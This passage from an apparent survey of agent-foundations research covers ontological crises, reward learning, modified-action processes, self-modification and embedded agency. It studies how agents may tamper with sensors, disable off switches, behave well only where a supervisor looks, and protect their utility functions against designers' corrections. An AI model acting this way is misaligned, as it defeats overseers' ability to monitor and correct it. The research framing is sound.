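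The match can also assign utility to a state that the goal was not about. Suppose the agent instead discovers the cover, so its new model has the states "dark", "lit" and "covered". When the lamp is covered, it is dark but the sensor reads "on". In the old model, only a lit lamp gives that reading. If $w$ is the weight with which "covered" matches the old "on", the observation term for this state is $-\ln w$. This term is smallest at $w=1$, so the covered lamp inherits a utility of 1. "Cover" then scores 1 and "repair" scores 0.8, so the agent covers the sensor.

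The transition terms may reduce $w$, for example if the agent has a switch that changes the reading of a lit lamp but not of a covered one. They can never reduce it to 0, the correct value, because the penalty would be infinite. The lamp and the sensor always agreed in the old model, so we can't tell from its structure whether the goal was about the lamp or the sensor. Designers face the same ambiguity when they match a specification to the first model an agent learns.

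### Rewards that an experiment can estimate

Kosoy (2019), in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, avoids translation by defining rewards that every ontology can evaluate. Models may differ in what they include, but each one predicts what the agent will observe under any given policy. Kosoy calls the full set of these predictions an instrumental state. If two hidden states lead to the same predictions for every policy, they correspond to the same instrumental state and must have the same reward.

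The reward function $r$ also has to be continuous and affine. An affine function respects mixtures:

$$r(p\theta+(1-p)\theta')=p\,r(\theta)+(1-p)\,r(\theta')$$

Here $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are instrumental states and $p$ is a probability. No observation can distinguish the mixture on the left from a lottery between the two states, so by the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem the mixture's utility should equal the lottery's expected utility.

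Kosoy proves that these are exactly the reward functions that some experiment can estimate. An experiment here is a policy that is certain to stop, together with a bounded score for what the agent observes along the way. The experiment's expected score equals the reward of the state it starts in. For the lamp, the experiment could be to remove any cover and read the sensor, with a score of 1 for "on". A lit lamp then has a reward of 1, and a covered dark lamp has a reward of 0. When the agent changes its model, it only has to work out the expected score of the same experiment under the new model.

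The agent doesn't have to run the experiment each time. Kosoy imagines a machine that shapes scrap metal into paperclips inside a closed box. It can open a shutter to look inside, but doing so makes the tools move chaotically and ruins the work. The machine opens the shutter now and then to learn which levers produce paperclips, and otherwise keeps it closed.

The restriction to observable differences makes learning possible. Suppose a sealed box contains a lamp and has two buttons. Under one hypothesis the left button lights the lamp, under another the right one does, and under both nothing outside the box ever changes. An agent that wants the lamp lit could never learn which button to press. Kosoy compares this goal to that of a donor who cares about a Flying Spaghetti Monster whose condition affects nothing else.

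For instrumental rewards, Kosoy proves an upper bound on the agent's regret, which is how much lower its expected reward is than that of an agent that knew the environment from the start. The proof assumes that no mistake is irreversible and that the agent can see which state it is in, though not what the state means. For example, a robot that sorts gold and silver balls by weight might see their colours but have to find out which metal is heavier.

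An agent's death doesn't fit these assumptions. A bodyguard robot may have to block a bullet with its own body, and it will then never observe whether the person survives. If all histories after its destruction consist of the same blank observation, they have the same reward, and the robot has no reason to prefer the one in which the person lives. Kosoy could allow rewards that no experiment reveals, but would then lose the guarantee of learning.

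More fundamentally, the agent can interfere with the experiment. If it replaces the lamp's sensor with one that always reads "on", removing the cover and reading the sensor gives a score of 1 even in a dark room. The experiment works against a cover only because the designer anticipated covers. A longer experiment could test the sensor against a known light source, but the agent could then tamper with that source.

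The reward for a dim lamp also depends on the choice of experiment. It is 0.6 if the score is 1 when a single reading shows "on", and 0.36 if two independent readings must both show "on". Kosoy leaves open how to get from a goal in one ontology to a full instrumental reward function, and doesn't know whether de Blanc's translation would produce an affine one.

### Finding a file in every possible world

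Leake and Persson, in *formalizing the qaci alignment formal goal*, look for something that is easier to recognise than a lamp or a diamond, namely a particular file on a particular computer. Their proposal is QACI, short for "question-answer counterfactual interval". It defines a goal by what would have happened if that file had contained a question:

1. Take a hypothesis about how the universe begins and develops, with more weight on some hypotheses than on others.
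2. Search for a program $f$ that reads the file out of a state of that universe, and a program $g$ that rebuilds the state with any other file of the same length in its place. Simple and fast pairs get more weight, as do replacements that leave the past mostly unchanged.
3. Replace the file with a request such as "return a good scoring of actions", and let the universe run on from there.
4. Find the answer that appears later in this altered history. It has to be a mathematical expression for a function that gives each action a score from 0 to 1.
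5. Combine the functions from all hypotheses and locations, for instance by averaging them. The AI then looks for an action with a high combined score.

Two more files, one from before the question file and one from after it, help to identify the right place and time. They would likely contain things like the AI's code and a copy of Wikipedia. Each answer also needs a signature that takes a very large amount of computation to produce, so that $f$ can't generate an answer instead of finding one.

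The file is the same string of bits whatever the universe consists of, which helps when the ontology changes. A program that reads the file from a universe of atoms will differ from one that reads it from quantum fields, but the test for success is the same. If the file has 1,000 random bits, a given string matches it by chance with probability $2^{-1000}$. No one has to find the lamp in the model, because the people who answer the question can decide what a dim lamp is worth.

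An exact match still doesn't show that the search has found the right copy. Someone elsewhere in the universe, or in control of a simulation, could create the same file and supply their own answers. Suppose the genuine answers give "repair" 0.8 and "cover" 0, while the false ones give "repair" 0 and "cover" 1. If the AI simply averages the answers, it covers the sensor once false locations have more than 4/9 of the weight. Leake and Persson try to prevent this by choosing the matching states closest in time, but they still worry about hijacked simulations. They doubt that linking the search to the AI's own actions would help much.

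The definition is also incomplete, because Leake and Persson don't supply a signature function that people can feasibly compute but even a superintelligent AI can't forge. The full search is far too large to run, so the AI would have to guess its result. Even with a perfect search, the goal would only be as good as the answer people gave.

### Valuing events instead of worlds

In an ontological crisis, an agent has changed how it describes the world, and its utility function needs a complete description of the world as input. Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, argues that rational preferences don't need such an input. He rejects "reductive utility", the view that a world is a complete physical configuration and utility is a computable function of worlds. On this view, if the world consists of quarks and someone cares about beauty, their utility function has to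 contain a procedure that detects beauty in arrangements of quarks.

Demski's alternative uses the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, which gives probabilities and values directly to events, such as "the lamp is on". Events can be combined with "and", "or" and "not", but there need not be any complete worlds underneath them. The framework is less radical than it may sound. Easwaran, in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, counts Richard Jeffrey's theory, along with Savage's, as part of the orthodox view. Its central condition applies to any two events $A$ and $B$ that can't both happen:

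$$V(A\text{ or }B)=\frac{P(A)\,V(A)+P(B)\,V(B)}{P(A)+P(B)}$$

Suppose "the lamp is on" has value 1, and the agent learns that a lit lamp can be dim or bright, with equal probability. The old event keeps its value, and the condition requires only that the values of "dim" and "bright" average 1. The agent's goal is never undefined. In the same way, "this stone is a diamond" can remain an event with a value while the agent's theory of physics changes. The agent then evaluates an arrangement of quantum fields partly by how likely it is to be a diamond.

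However, the condition doesn't determine which values to choose. Values of 1 and 1 for "dim" and "bright" are coherent, but so are 0.6 and 1.4. The agent must also learn how facts about fields bear on whether something is a diamond, so part of the translation problem has moved from its utilities to its beliefs. A reviewer of the post agrees that changing ontologies are a real problem, but finds only a hint of a solution in it. A full solution would need to specify the language the agent uses to form events and how observations change the values of those events, and include a proof that the resulting agent behaves well.

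A more conservative option is to keep a utility function but define it on large-scale objects such as lamps. The agent would then learn physics as a more detailed account of how those objects behave, and every new theory would have to include them. This works well for goals about lamps or diamonds. It is less clear that it works for human values, because people seem to value things under several descriptions that don't fit together well.

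Demski's other argument is about goals that no program can evaluate on complete worlds. Suppose lighting the lamp at any time is worth 10 and never lighting it is worth −10. A program that reads an endless history can return 10 once the lamp is lit, but it can never return −10, because the lamp might still be lit later. An agent that values events needs only a probability that the lamp will stay dark forever. Suppose it starts with a probability of 1/2 that the lamp is never lit, and probabilities of 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on that it is lit at step 1, 2, 3 and so on. The expected value is 0 at first, about −3.3 after one dark step and −6 after two. The agent can calculate each of these values and so can tell that waiting makes things worse.

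The reviewer replies that the probabilities can be uncomputable too. Suppose the lamp comes on at the step when a randomly chosen program halts. A computer can calculate the probability of any finite stretch of this history, but not the probability that the lamp ever comes on. Demski prefers a version based on logical induction, a method of forming expectations that no easily computed betting strategy can exploit without limit. He concedes that if waiting has a real benefit, such an agent could keep expecting to act later and never do so.

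### A system that revises its model and its goal together

*OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) describes an AI system that already changes its ontology while it works. The system was tested on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games whose rules and goals are not given in advance. It sees only the screen and any rewards. A language model writes programs that identify objects on the screen, predict what each action will do, and predict which changes will bring a reward. The model also keeps notes in ordinary language about ideas still too vague to program.

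The games are deterministic, so if the same action on the same type of object has different effects, the system takes this as a sign that its ontology lacks a distinction. In one of the paper's examples, the action "right" moves the player six times and does nothing four times. The paper's formula gives this record an uncertainty of 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the system separates the cases by whether there is a wall to the right, the average uncertainty falls to 0.59, because each group now contains only one effect. The system accepts a new property only if it reduces the uncertainty by at least 0.05 and enough observations support it. It also uses the remaining uncertainty to choose which actions to try next.

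A candidate goal is a true-or-false condition on the objects the system has identified, such as "the door is unlocked and the player is at the door". When a prediction fails, the system can rewrite its objects, rules and goal together. It accepts the new programs only if they reproduce the recorded changes and rewards.

With Claude Opus 4.8 as its language model, OPINE-World scored 78.4 percent on the 25 public games, compared with 1.5 percent for Opus 4.8 alone. The score measures efficiency relative to human players. The system completed 20 games, and the strongest other system compared completed 14. Without the uncertainty records, OPINE-World completed 12 games and scored 58.2 percent, often because it never discovered a rule it needed to continue. With a limit of 400 actions per game, the full system scored 66 percent, the version without the records scored 53 percent, and a version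 that replaced the records with occasional random exploration of objects scored 39 percent.

These results show that a system can revise its ontology and still find a workable goal, but they cover only deterministic games with discrete steps. OPINE-World would treat a lamp repair that fails at random one time in five as a sign of a missing property. Courtis and colleagues also note that a model that fits past observations may still be wrong about states the system hasn't visited, and that a single game can use up to 2 billion tokens, the units of text that a language model processes.

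OPINE-World also doesn't carry a fixed goal from one ontology to the next. Its goal is a hypothesis about what the environment rewards, and new rewards can overturn it. Suppose its hypothesis is "the lamp is lit", and it then receives a reward after covering the sensor of an unlit lamp. It would have to drop that hypothesis to fit the rewards it has received, and "the sensor reads 'on'" would be a natural replacement.

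## When the agent does not fully control its present or later actions

In the lamp example, an agent that chooses "repair" always carries out a repair. In a real room, a robot's gripper may slip, a supervisor may stop the robot, or someone may change its goal before it finishes. The action that the agent's policy selects (the chosen action) can then differ from what happens in the environment (the executed action).

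Suppose the agent has a faulty gripper. When the agent chooses "repair", the gripper carries out the repair with probability 0.9 and otherwise covers the sensor. A repair still works with probability 0.8, so the choice has an expected utility of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Before choosing, the agent can steady the gripper. This makes the gripper reliable but lowers utility by 0.05. Steadying first has an expected utility of 0.8 − 0.05 = 0.75, so it is the better plan.

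An agent that assumes its commands are always executed expects 0.80 if it doesn't steady the gripper and 0.75 if it does, so it doesn't steady it and gets 0.72 on average. Its utility function and its model of the lamp are correct, but it mistakenly treats choosing a command as choosing the action that is carried out.

### What an agent chooses between

Expected utility theory ranks options but doesn't specify what counts as an option. The natural answer is that options are the acts an agent can perform. Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, argues that this is almost right, but that everything depends on how we describe the acts. He uses a standard formula for the expected utility of an option $X$, which averages over the possible outcomes $O$:

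$$EU(X)=\sum_O P(O\mid X)\,U(O)$$

Suppose someone finds a blueberry but thinks it may be a poisonous tutsan berry. If they eat it, they will in fact be eating a blueberry. But if we describe the option as "I eat a blueberry", the formula leaves out the risk of poison, because the description rules out a tutsan berry. The agent with the faulty gripper makes the same mistake if it treats "the gripper repairs the lamp" as an option. Given that the gripper repairs the lamp, the lamp is lit with probability 0.8, but this calculation leaves out the possibility that the gripper slips.

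A description can also contain too little. Suppose someone is rewarded for closing their eyes unintentionally and punished for closing them intentionally, so they sensibly decide to keep them open. If their eyes closed anyway, it would probably be unintentional, so "I close my eyes" has a high expected utility. But they can't choose to close their eyes unintentionally.

Schwarz therefore wants options to meet several conditions. The agent must be able to bring about each option, every act it can perform must correspond to some option, and no option may entail another. Standard models of choice also suggest that an agent should be able to become certain of an option just by deciding on it. This rules out "I eat the blueberry" as an option for someone who has a blueberry and a tutsan berry in front of them and can't tell which is which. They know that one of their choices would make the sentence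 true, but no decision could make them certain that it is true.

These conditions are hard to meet together. Richard Jeffrey gave the example of a marksman who adjusts his posture to the wind and the quality of his rifle. He can hold the rifle in thousands of slightly different ways, and each must count as a separate option. But he can't describe these positions, let alone become certain that he has taken a particular one.

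One popular solution is to treat options as tryings, intentions or decisions. This explains why a person who fears paralysis has no special reason to raise an arm. "I raise my arm" looks attractive because it rules out paralysis, but "I try to raise my arm" doesn't. Schwarz objects that "I decide to shoot at the target" still doesn't distinguish between the marksman's thousands of positions, and that the marksman wouldn't know he was making a decision described by exact joint angles. People can also be unsure what they have decided, or whether they have the willpower to decide it.

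Jeffrey's own solution was to make each option a set of probabilities for different acts. On this view, the agent with the faulty gripper has the option "repair with probability 0.9 and cover with probability 0.1". Schwarz thinks this is partly right, but asks how the agent could know which probabilities are available to it. He imagines a robot whose command to move left fails if a wall is in the way, and fails half the time if the floor is slippery. Its designer could program in a formula that calculates the chance of success from the robot's beliefs about walls and floors. But with a fixed formula, the robot could not discover other reasons why the command fails.

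Schwarz proposes that an agent's probabilities should also cover a set of labels that describe nothing. Each label $X^*$ stands for one control state $X$, an internal state that sets off behaviour, such as a motor command. If the agent selects $X^*$, it becomes certain of $X^*$, and this causes $X$. The label has no logical connection to any fact about the world, so certainty about it rules nothing out. The agent learns from experience what tends to follow. For the gripper, it learns that

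$$P(\text{repair executed}\mid X^*)=0.9,\qquad P(\text{cover executed}\mid X^*)=0.1$$

The agent then calculates an expected utility of 0.72 for $X^*$. If the gripper wears out, the agent can lower the 0.9. Jeffrey's probabilities follow from what the agent has learned, so nobody has to supply them in advance.

Schwarz points out that artificial intelligence already uses roughly this approach, with a model that predicts the next state from the present state and a motor command. He extends it to all rational choice. Ordinary descriptions such as "eat a berry" are still good enough for most purposes, because the possibilities they leave out rarely change which option is best.

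The proposal works less well when something interferes with the control state itself. Schwarz imagines a demon that detects which way a person is about to decide to turn and makes them decide the opposite. Someone with a good reason to turn left will then decide to turn right, even though turning right has lower expected utility. Schwarz excludes such cases by restricting decision theory to agents with full control over their decisions, but he worries that he may also have to exclude people who only suspect a demon. Suppose someone suspects a demon that would kill anyone about to decide to turn left. Given that this person has decided to turn left, there can have been no such demon, so the formula gives the danger no weight. The restriction is significant for artificial agents, because a supervisor could monitor and overwrite their control states in much the same way.

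### Modified-action decision processes

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, study what agents learn when the executed action can differ from the chosen one. They start from a Markov decision process, which is a POMDP whose state the agent can see, and add a function

$$P_A(a\mid\pi,s)$$

This is the probability that action $a$ happens in state $s$ if the agent's policy is $\pi$. They call the result a modified-action Markov decision process. For the faulty gripper,

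$$\begin{aligned}P_A(\text{repair}\mid\pi,s)&=0.9\,\pi(\text{repair}\mid s)\\P_A(\text{cover}\mid\pi,s)&=\pi(\text{cover}\mid s)+0.1\,\pi(\text{repair}\mid s)\end{aligned}$$

Here the modification depends only on what the policy chooses in the present state, but in general it can depend on the whole policy. The definition therefore covers a supervisor who inspects the agent's neural network and lets the agent act only if the network looks safe. It also covers a list of forbidden actions, physical damage, and errors from compressing a policy to fit on smaller hardware.

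Langlois and Everitt then ask what several reinforcement learning methods, which improve a policy from experience of rewards, would learn in such a process. Three of the methods keep a table $Q(s,a)$ that estimates the total discounted reward after action $a$ in state $s$. After each step, the learner takes the entry for the executed action and moves it towards

$$r+\gamma\,Q(s',a')$$

where $r$ is the reward and $s'$ the next state. The methods differ in the next action $a'$:

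- Q-learning uses the action with the highest entry for $s'$.
- Virtual Sarsa draws an action from the agent's own policy, whatever then happens in the environment.
- Empirical Sarsa uses the action that is actually executed in $s'$.

Evolution strategies don't need a table. They try out many policies and search for one with a high total reward.

All these methods aim at the same policy when every chosen action is executed. Otherwise they come apart:

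| Method | What it optimises in the limit | Steadies the gripper? |
|---|---|---|
| evolution strategies | reward in the actual process | yes |
| Q-learning | reward as if every chosen action were executed | no |
| Virtual Sarsa | reward as if every chosen action were executed | no |
| Empirical Sarsa | reward with later modifications but without the present one | yes |

Q-learning does not account for the slips because it assigns credit to the action that happened rather than the one commanded. When the gripper covers the sensor, the learner records a utility of 0 for "cover", and the entry for "repair" stays at 0.8 however often the command fails.

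Empirical Sarsa chooses correctly in the gripper example only because steadying happens at an earlier step. At that step, it compares 0.75 for steadying with the 0.72 it would actually get later. If "steady" and "repair" were alternatives at the same step, it would not account for the slip that might immediately follow, so it would compare 0.75 with 0.80 and choose "repair".

Empirical Sarsa may also have nothing to converge to. In Langlois and Everitt's counterexample, the agent has three actions in its starting state. Action 1 is worth 2 and action 2 is worth −2. If the policy chooses action 3 with certainty, action 2 is executed instead; otherwise action 3 is executed as chosen. Suppose action 3 gives a reward of 1 and returns the agent to the same state, with a discount of 0.9. If the agent plans to take action 1 next time, action 3 is worth 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, so it should switch to action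 3. If it always chooses action 3, the next executed action will be action 2, so action 3 is worth only 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8 and it should switch back to action 1. Mixing actions 1 and 3 isn't stable either. The agent would mix them only if both were worth 2, but then its next action would also be worth 2, which would make action 3 worth 2.8.

Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa converge, and that Empirical Sarsa does if a solution exists. The proofs require a finite table, suitable learning rates, and every action to be executed infinitely often in every state. A supervisor who always blocks a certain action would violate the last condition. For evolution strategies, they show only that a policy with the highest possible reward is optimal, which is true by definition, and don't prove that the search finds such a policy.

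The differences matter because an agent can escape a modification in two ways. It can move to a state where it has more freedom, for example by hiding from a supervisor or disabling an off switch. It can also change its policy to avoid triggering the modification. A reward maximiser has an incentive to do both. Empirical Sarsa gives an agent only the first incentive, and the other two methods give it neither.

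### Learners under supervision

Langlois and Everitt test the methods in a small environment where the agent chooses whether to perform a task in a simulation or in reality, but ends up in the other setting with probability 0.1. It can then complete the task properly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Completing it properly earns 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 in the simulation and 3 in reality. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent receives a reward of −3.

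Each method learned the same policy in all 100 training runs. The last column gives the average reward that follows from these rules.

| Method | Chooses | In the simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, Virtual Sarsa | reality | exploits | tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | simulation | exploits | tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| evolution strategy | reality | completes | exploits | 2.7 |

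An agent that chose reality and always completed the task properly would get an average reward of 1.8. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa do far worse because they keep trying an exploit that the supervisor keeps stopping. The evolution strategy gets the most reward by behaving well only where the supervisor looks. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa may still be preferable here, because the supervisor can see from their failures that the reward is flawed.

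The experiments also use simplified versions of two grid environments by Jan Leike and others. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent before it reaches its goal, unless the agent first disables its off switch. In the other, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions are random. After 100 million training steps, the policies trained with Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone but drank the whisky. The policies trained with Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy avoided the whisky but disabled the off switch. Virtual Sarsa's result was less stable because individual runs switched between strategies.

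Leike and colleagues had suggested that the agent's behavior depends on whether its learning method learns about the policy it is following, as Sarsa does, or about a different one, as Q-learning does. Virtual Sarsa is evidence against this, since it learns about the policy it is following but behaves like Q-learning.

No single method handles both environments correctly, because each one either accounts for modifications or ignores them. The designer can handle both by choosing what to record. If a Q-learner records the command "repair" instead of what the gripper did, it treats slips as part of the environment's response. Its entry for "repair" falls to 0.72, and it steadies the gripper. The designer can still record the executed action when a supervisor intervenes, so that the agent has no reason to resist. This amounts to using Schwarz's control states as options for some causes of failure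 but not for others. It works only if the modification depends on the choice in the present state, so it wouldn't help with a supervisor who simulates the whole policy.

### Drawing the gap between choice and execution

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, represent the same gap with causal graphs. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. In their simplest example, a mouse chooses to go left or right on ice, and with probability 0.25 it slips in the opposite direction. Cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Choosing "right" gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing "left" gets it with probability 0.3. If the mouse slipped with probability 0.75 instead, these two probabilities would be swapped, and it should choose "left" because it would then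 probably end up on the right.

The graph has separate nodes for the mouse's decision $D$, its position $X$ and its utility $U$, joined as $D\to X\to U$. A second kind of graph adds a node for the mechanism behind each variable, such as the slip probability or the mouse's decision rule. An arrow leads from one mechanism to another if changing the first changes the second. To test for an arrow from the slip probability to the decision rule, an experimenter changes the slip probability, gives the mouse time to learn about it, and checks whether its decision rule changes.

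Kenton and colleagues redraw the modified-action process with a node $X_t$ for the executed action between the decision $D_t$ and the state. Langlois and Everitt's diagram had an arrow from the modification to the policy, which could suggest that the agent sees the result of the modification before it chooses. In the new diagram, the agent sees only the state, and a separate arrow shows that its decision rule depends on how the modification works.

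For the faulty gripper, the experiment would be to make the gripper reliable and retrain the agent. A reward maximiser would stop steadying it, so there is an arrow from the gripper's mechanism to the agent's decision rule. A Q-learner that records executed actions never steadies the gripper, so there is no such arrow. The Q-learner would still count as an agent, because it would adapt if covering the sensor lit the lamp and repairing didn't. Kenton and colleagues' proofs assume agents that respond optimally to every change, so their graph describes the reward maximiser.

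They also warn that we can't always infer an agent's incentives from a graph without mechanisms, and they list Langlois and Everitt's paper among those that infer incentives this way. The method is reliable only if no mechanism apart from the agent's decision rules has an incoming arrow. This condition fails when the supervisor simulates the agent's policy, because the executed action then depends on the whole decision rule. This casts some doubt on the general claims about incentives, but the convergence proofs and the experiments don't depend on the graphs.

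Under this definition, a trained policy that can no longer learn usually isn't an agent, though the policy together with its training process is. If the gripper starts to slip after training ends, a fixed policy will keep sending the same command.

### When a later self has a different goal

An agent may control its present action completely and still not control what it does next, because something changes its utility function. Heinisch compares three ways to plan for this, and a commenter on the post added another. Let $u_t$ be the utility function the agent has at step $t$:

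- A current-goal agent judges the whole future by its present function and assumes that it will keep acting on it.
- A step-by-step agent judges each step $t$ by $u_t$.
- A hindsight agent judges everything by the function it will have at the end.
- The commenter's predictive agent judges the future by its present function, but expects its later choices to follow its later functions.

Heinisch tests the first three with Orseau and Ring's Simpleton Gambit, in which the agent can have maximal utility from then on if it agrees to become a simpleton that always takes the same default action.

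Suppose that in a lamp version, an agent that refuses gets an expected utility of 0.8 at the present step and at each of $n$ later steps. If it accepts, it gets 0 now, and its new utility function gives 1 at every step while the lamp stays dark. The step-by-step agent compares $n$ with $0.8(n+1)$, so it accepts if $n$ is greater than 4. The hindsight agent also applies the new function to the present step, so it compares $n+1$ with $0.8(n+1)$ and always accepts.

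The current-goal agent assumes it will go on repairing lamps whether or not it accepts, so it refuses only because accepting involves a loss at the present step. Without that loss, it would be indifferent. The predictive agent refuses because it expects darkness if it accepts.

Heinisch rejects the hindsight agent because it would seize every such opportunity, and the current-goal agent because it prepares for actions it predictably won't take. That leaves the step-by-step agent, which Heinisch compares to people who choose bliss over the power to achieve more later. A commenter objected that, whenever this agent can influence its future utility functions, it will also push them towards ones that are easy to satisfy.

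Another example in the discussion shows what the predictive agent gains. An agent chooses A or B twice. After the first choice, a program changes the payoffs stored in the agent's memory:

| Choices | Original payoff | Altered payoff |
|---|---|---|
| A, then A | 10 | −1 |
| A, then B | −1 | 10 |
| B, then A | 0 | 0 |
| B, then B | 1 | 1 |

The current-goal agent plans to choose A twice for a payoff of 10. It chooses A, but the altered payoffs then lead it to choose B, which leaves it with −1 by its original standard. The step-by-step and hindsight agents also choose A and then B, but on purpose, because they count the altered payoff of 10.

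The predictive agent reasons backwards. Its later self will choose B after either A or B. By the original payoffs, A then B is worth −1 and B then B is worth 1, so the agent starts with B and gets 1.

This is the best it can do if it can't stop the program. It would get 10 without the change, so it would give up as much as 9 to prevent the change. An agent that predicts its own altered choices therefore has a strong reason to protect its utility function, even from designers who want to correct a mistake in it.

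Heinisch doubted that an agent like AIXI could make this prediction, because AIXI doesn't treat itself as part of its environment. An approximation of AIXI might be able to if one of the programs it considers contained a simplified version of the agent. In the discussion, Heinisch liked the predictive agent but thought it was no longer really AIXI.

### Agents that can rewrite themselves

In the examples above, the change comes from outside or as part of a deal. Hibbard asks whether an agent that is free to rewrite itself would ever choose a different utility function. In his model, a policy $\pi$ returns both an action $a'$ and the policy $\pi'$ to use next. The value of a policy after a history $h$ is

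$$v(\pi,h)=u(h)+\gamma\,v(\pi',ha')$$

where the value of $ha'$ is the average over the observations that may follow. The agent's original policy $\pi^*$ always picks the action and next policy with the highest value. Hibbard proves that it always picks itself as the next policy, given three assumptions:

- The discount $\gamma$ is constant.
- The environment can't read or change the agent's program.
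- The agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement.

The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose that after some history, $\pi^*$ would switch to another policy $\pi'$. Then taking some action $a'$ and switching is worth strictly more than taking $a'$ and keeping $\pi^*$.
2. So there is at least one observation after which $\pi'$ does better than $\pi^*$.
3. But at that point, $\pi^*$ again picks the best of all combinations of an action and a next policy, including whatever $\pi'$ would pick. So $\pi'$ can't do better.

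The result depends on judging every policy by the present $u$, as Dewey's observation-utility maximiser does. Hibbard's agent is like the predictive agent in this respect, but a step-by-step agent could behave quite differently.

The proof doesn't apply to the program that alters the payoffs in the two-step example, because that program can write to the agent's memory. The proof also doesn't rule out learning. The agent can't use its current predictions to recognise that another way of predicting is more accurate, so Hibbard has it improve its predictions by looking back at its history. He acknowledges that a physical agent might still make a mistake or fail to prevent others from corrupting it.

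A small amount of error is enough to undo this kind of guarantee. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, consider an agent whose expected discounted utility is at most $\varepsilon$ below the best possible at the start. Each step has a utility from 0 to 1, so the most an agent can get from any point on is $1/(1-\gamma)$. They prove that at step $t$, the agent's expected loss over the rest of its future can be as large as

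$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}},\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

or at least within a factor of $\gamma$ of this. A loss at step $t$ is multiplied by $\gamma^{t-1}$ when the agent evaluates it at step 1. The later the loss comes, the larger it can be before it exceeds $\varepsilon$.

Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9 and a lit lamp gives utility 1 per step, so the maximum discounted total is 10. An agent with $\varepsilon=0.1$ starts within 1 percent of this maximum, but the bound on its loss grows to about 1 by step 23 and reaches the full 10 at step 45. To show that such losses can occur, Tětek and colleagues construct a chain of policies, each of which picks the next. Here, the agent keeps the lamp lit for 44 steps and then turns into one that leaves it dark forever. Discounted to step 1, the loss is 10 × 0.9⁴⁴, or about 0.097, which is within the permitted error.

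If the designer cares less about later steps, little has gone wrong, because the discounted loss never exceeds $\varepsilon$. But some designers may discount only because long-term planning takes too much computation, and they would care about the darkness after step 44 as much as the light before it. Heavier discounting makes the decline faster. With $\gamma=0.5$ and the same $\varepsilon$, the bound reaches its maximum by step 6.

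Tětek and colleagues contrast this with agents that optimise perfectly but have slightly wrong knowledge. If such an agent's utility function is off by at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, it loses at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. For $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.9$, that is 0.2 at every point in its life. If its probabilities are instead off by 0.01, it loses at most about 1.65. These bounds don't grow over time, because the agent never chooses a modification that looks worse by its own almost correct standards. The loss bound for an agent that discounts too heavily also stays constant over time.

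They also conclude that imperfect optimisers are safer without self-modification, but this depends on what they compare. A fixed policy could contain the same plan of 44 steps of light followed by permanent darkness, and it would also be within 0.1 of the best at the start. An agent without self-modification avoids the decline only if it stays nearly optimal at every later step. Self-modification is dangerous because it lets an agent replace the decision procedure that would have kept it nearly optimal.

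This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't imply that every imperfect agent will decline in this way. Tětek and colleagues assume that the agent can rewrite itself completely at any time, that its utility function and beliefs don't depend on such changes, and that nobody corrects it. They also treat the agent as separate from its environment, so the result doesn't cover agents that are part of the world and might treat their own actions as evidence about it. They suggest studying whether an agent that knew about its own errors would be more reluctant to modify itself. In their current model, this knowledge might not help, because the agent's reasoning about its errors could be wrong by the same $\varepsilon$.

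## When the agent is part of the world it models

An embedded agent is a physical part of the environment it reasons about. A robot that repairs a lamp, for example, is made of the same kinds of matter as the lamp, and its computer may run on the same electricity. AIXI isn't embedded, because its environment can send it inputs but can't change how it computes. Theorists call such agents dualistic or Cartesian, after Descartes's separation of mind and body.

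Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, compare a dualistic agent to a person playing a video game. The player sees only the screen, acts only through the controller and can keep every possible game in mind. The game is a function from button presses to pictures, and playing well means finding the best input. An embedded agent has no fixed input and output channels. It is smaller than its environment, can reason about and change itself, and is made of the same kinds of parts as everything around it.

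### Evaluating a world from outside

To maximise utility, an agent needs a function that gives an outcome for each action. But an embedded agent's action is itself a fact about the world. If the robot repairs the lamp, the actual world contains a repair and nothing that shows what covering the sensor would have done. When we write a decision problem on paper, we separate the agent from the world so that we can substitute different agents. Demski and Garrabrant argue that drawing this boundary is most of the work of setting up the problem, and that an agent inside the world can't observe where the boundary lies.

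Uncertainty about its own action doesn't give the agent a sensible function from actions to outcomes. In one example, an agent almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects the right path to go badly because it would be malfunctioning if it went there. If that is why it goes left, its choice doesn't depend on what the paths are like.

An agent that occasionally tries each action at random gets real data, but only about unplanned actions. Suppose the agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the employer can read its code. The employer may overlook a theft that happens at random once in a thousand shifts. Stealing therefore looks profitable in the agent's data, even though the employer won't hire an agent whose policy is to steal.

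A description of the whole world may also leave the utility undefined. Suppose a hypothesis describes two identical robots in two rooms that are identical except that the lamp is lit in only one. Even a complete description of this world doesn't determine whether "the lamp in my room is lit" is true, because it doesn't specify which robot is the agent. Demski and Garrabrant, following the philosopher Thomas Nagel, call such descriptions "views from nowhere". The agent needs a further hypothesis that connects the described world to its own experience.

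The agent is also smaller than the world that contains it, so it can't store an exact model of that world, and the true world may be missing from its hypotheses. Even then, if a Bayesian agent gives some predictor a prior weight of 1/8, its total logarithmic loss is never more than three bits worse than that predictor's. But this guarantee covers only predictions of the agent's observations, not the estimates of hidden variables that a goal about a lamp depends on.

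### Joint AIXI

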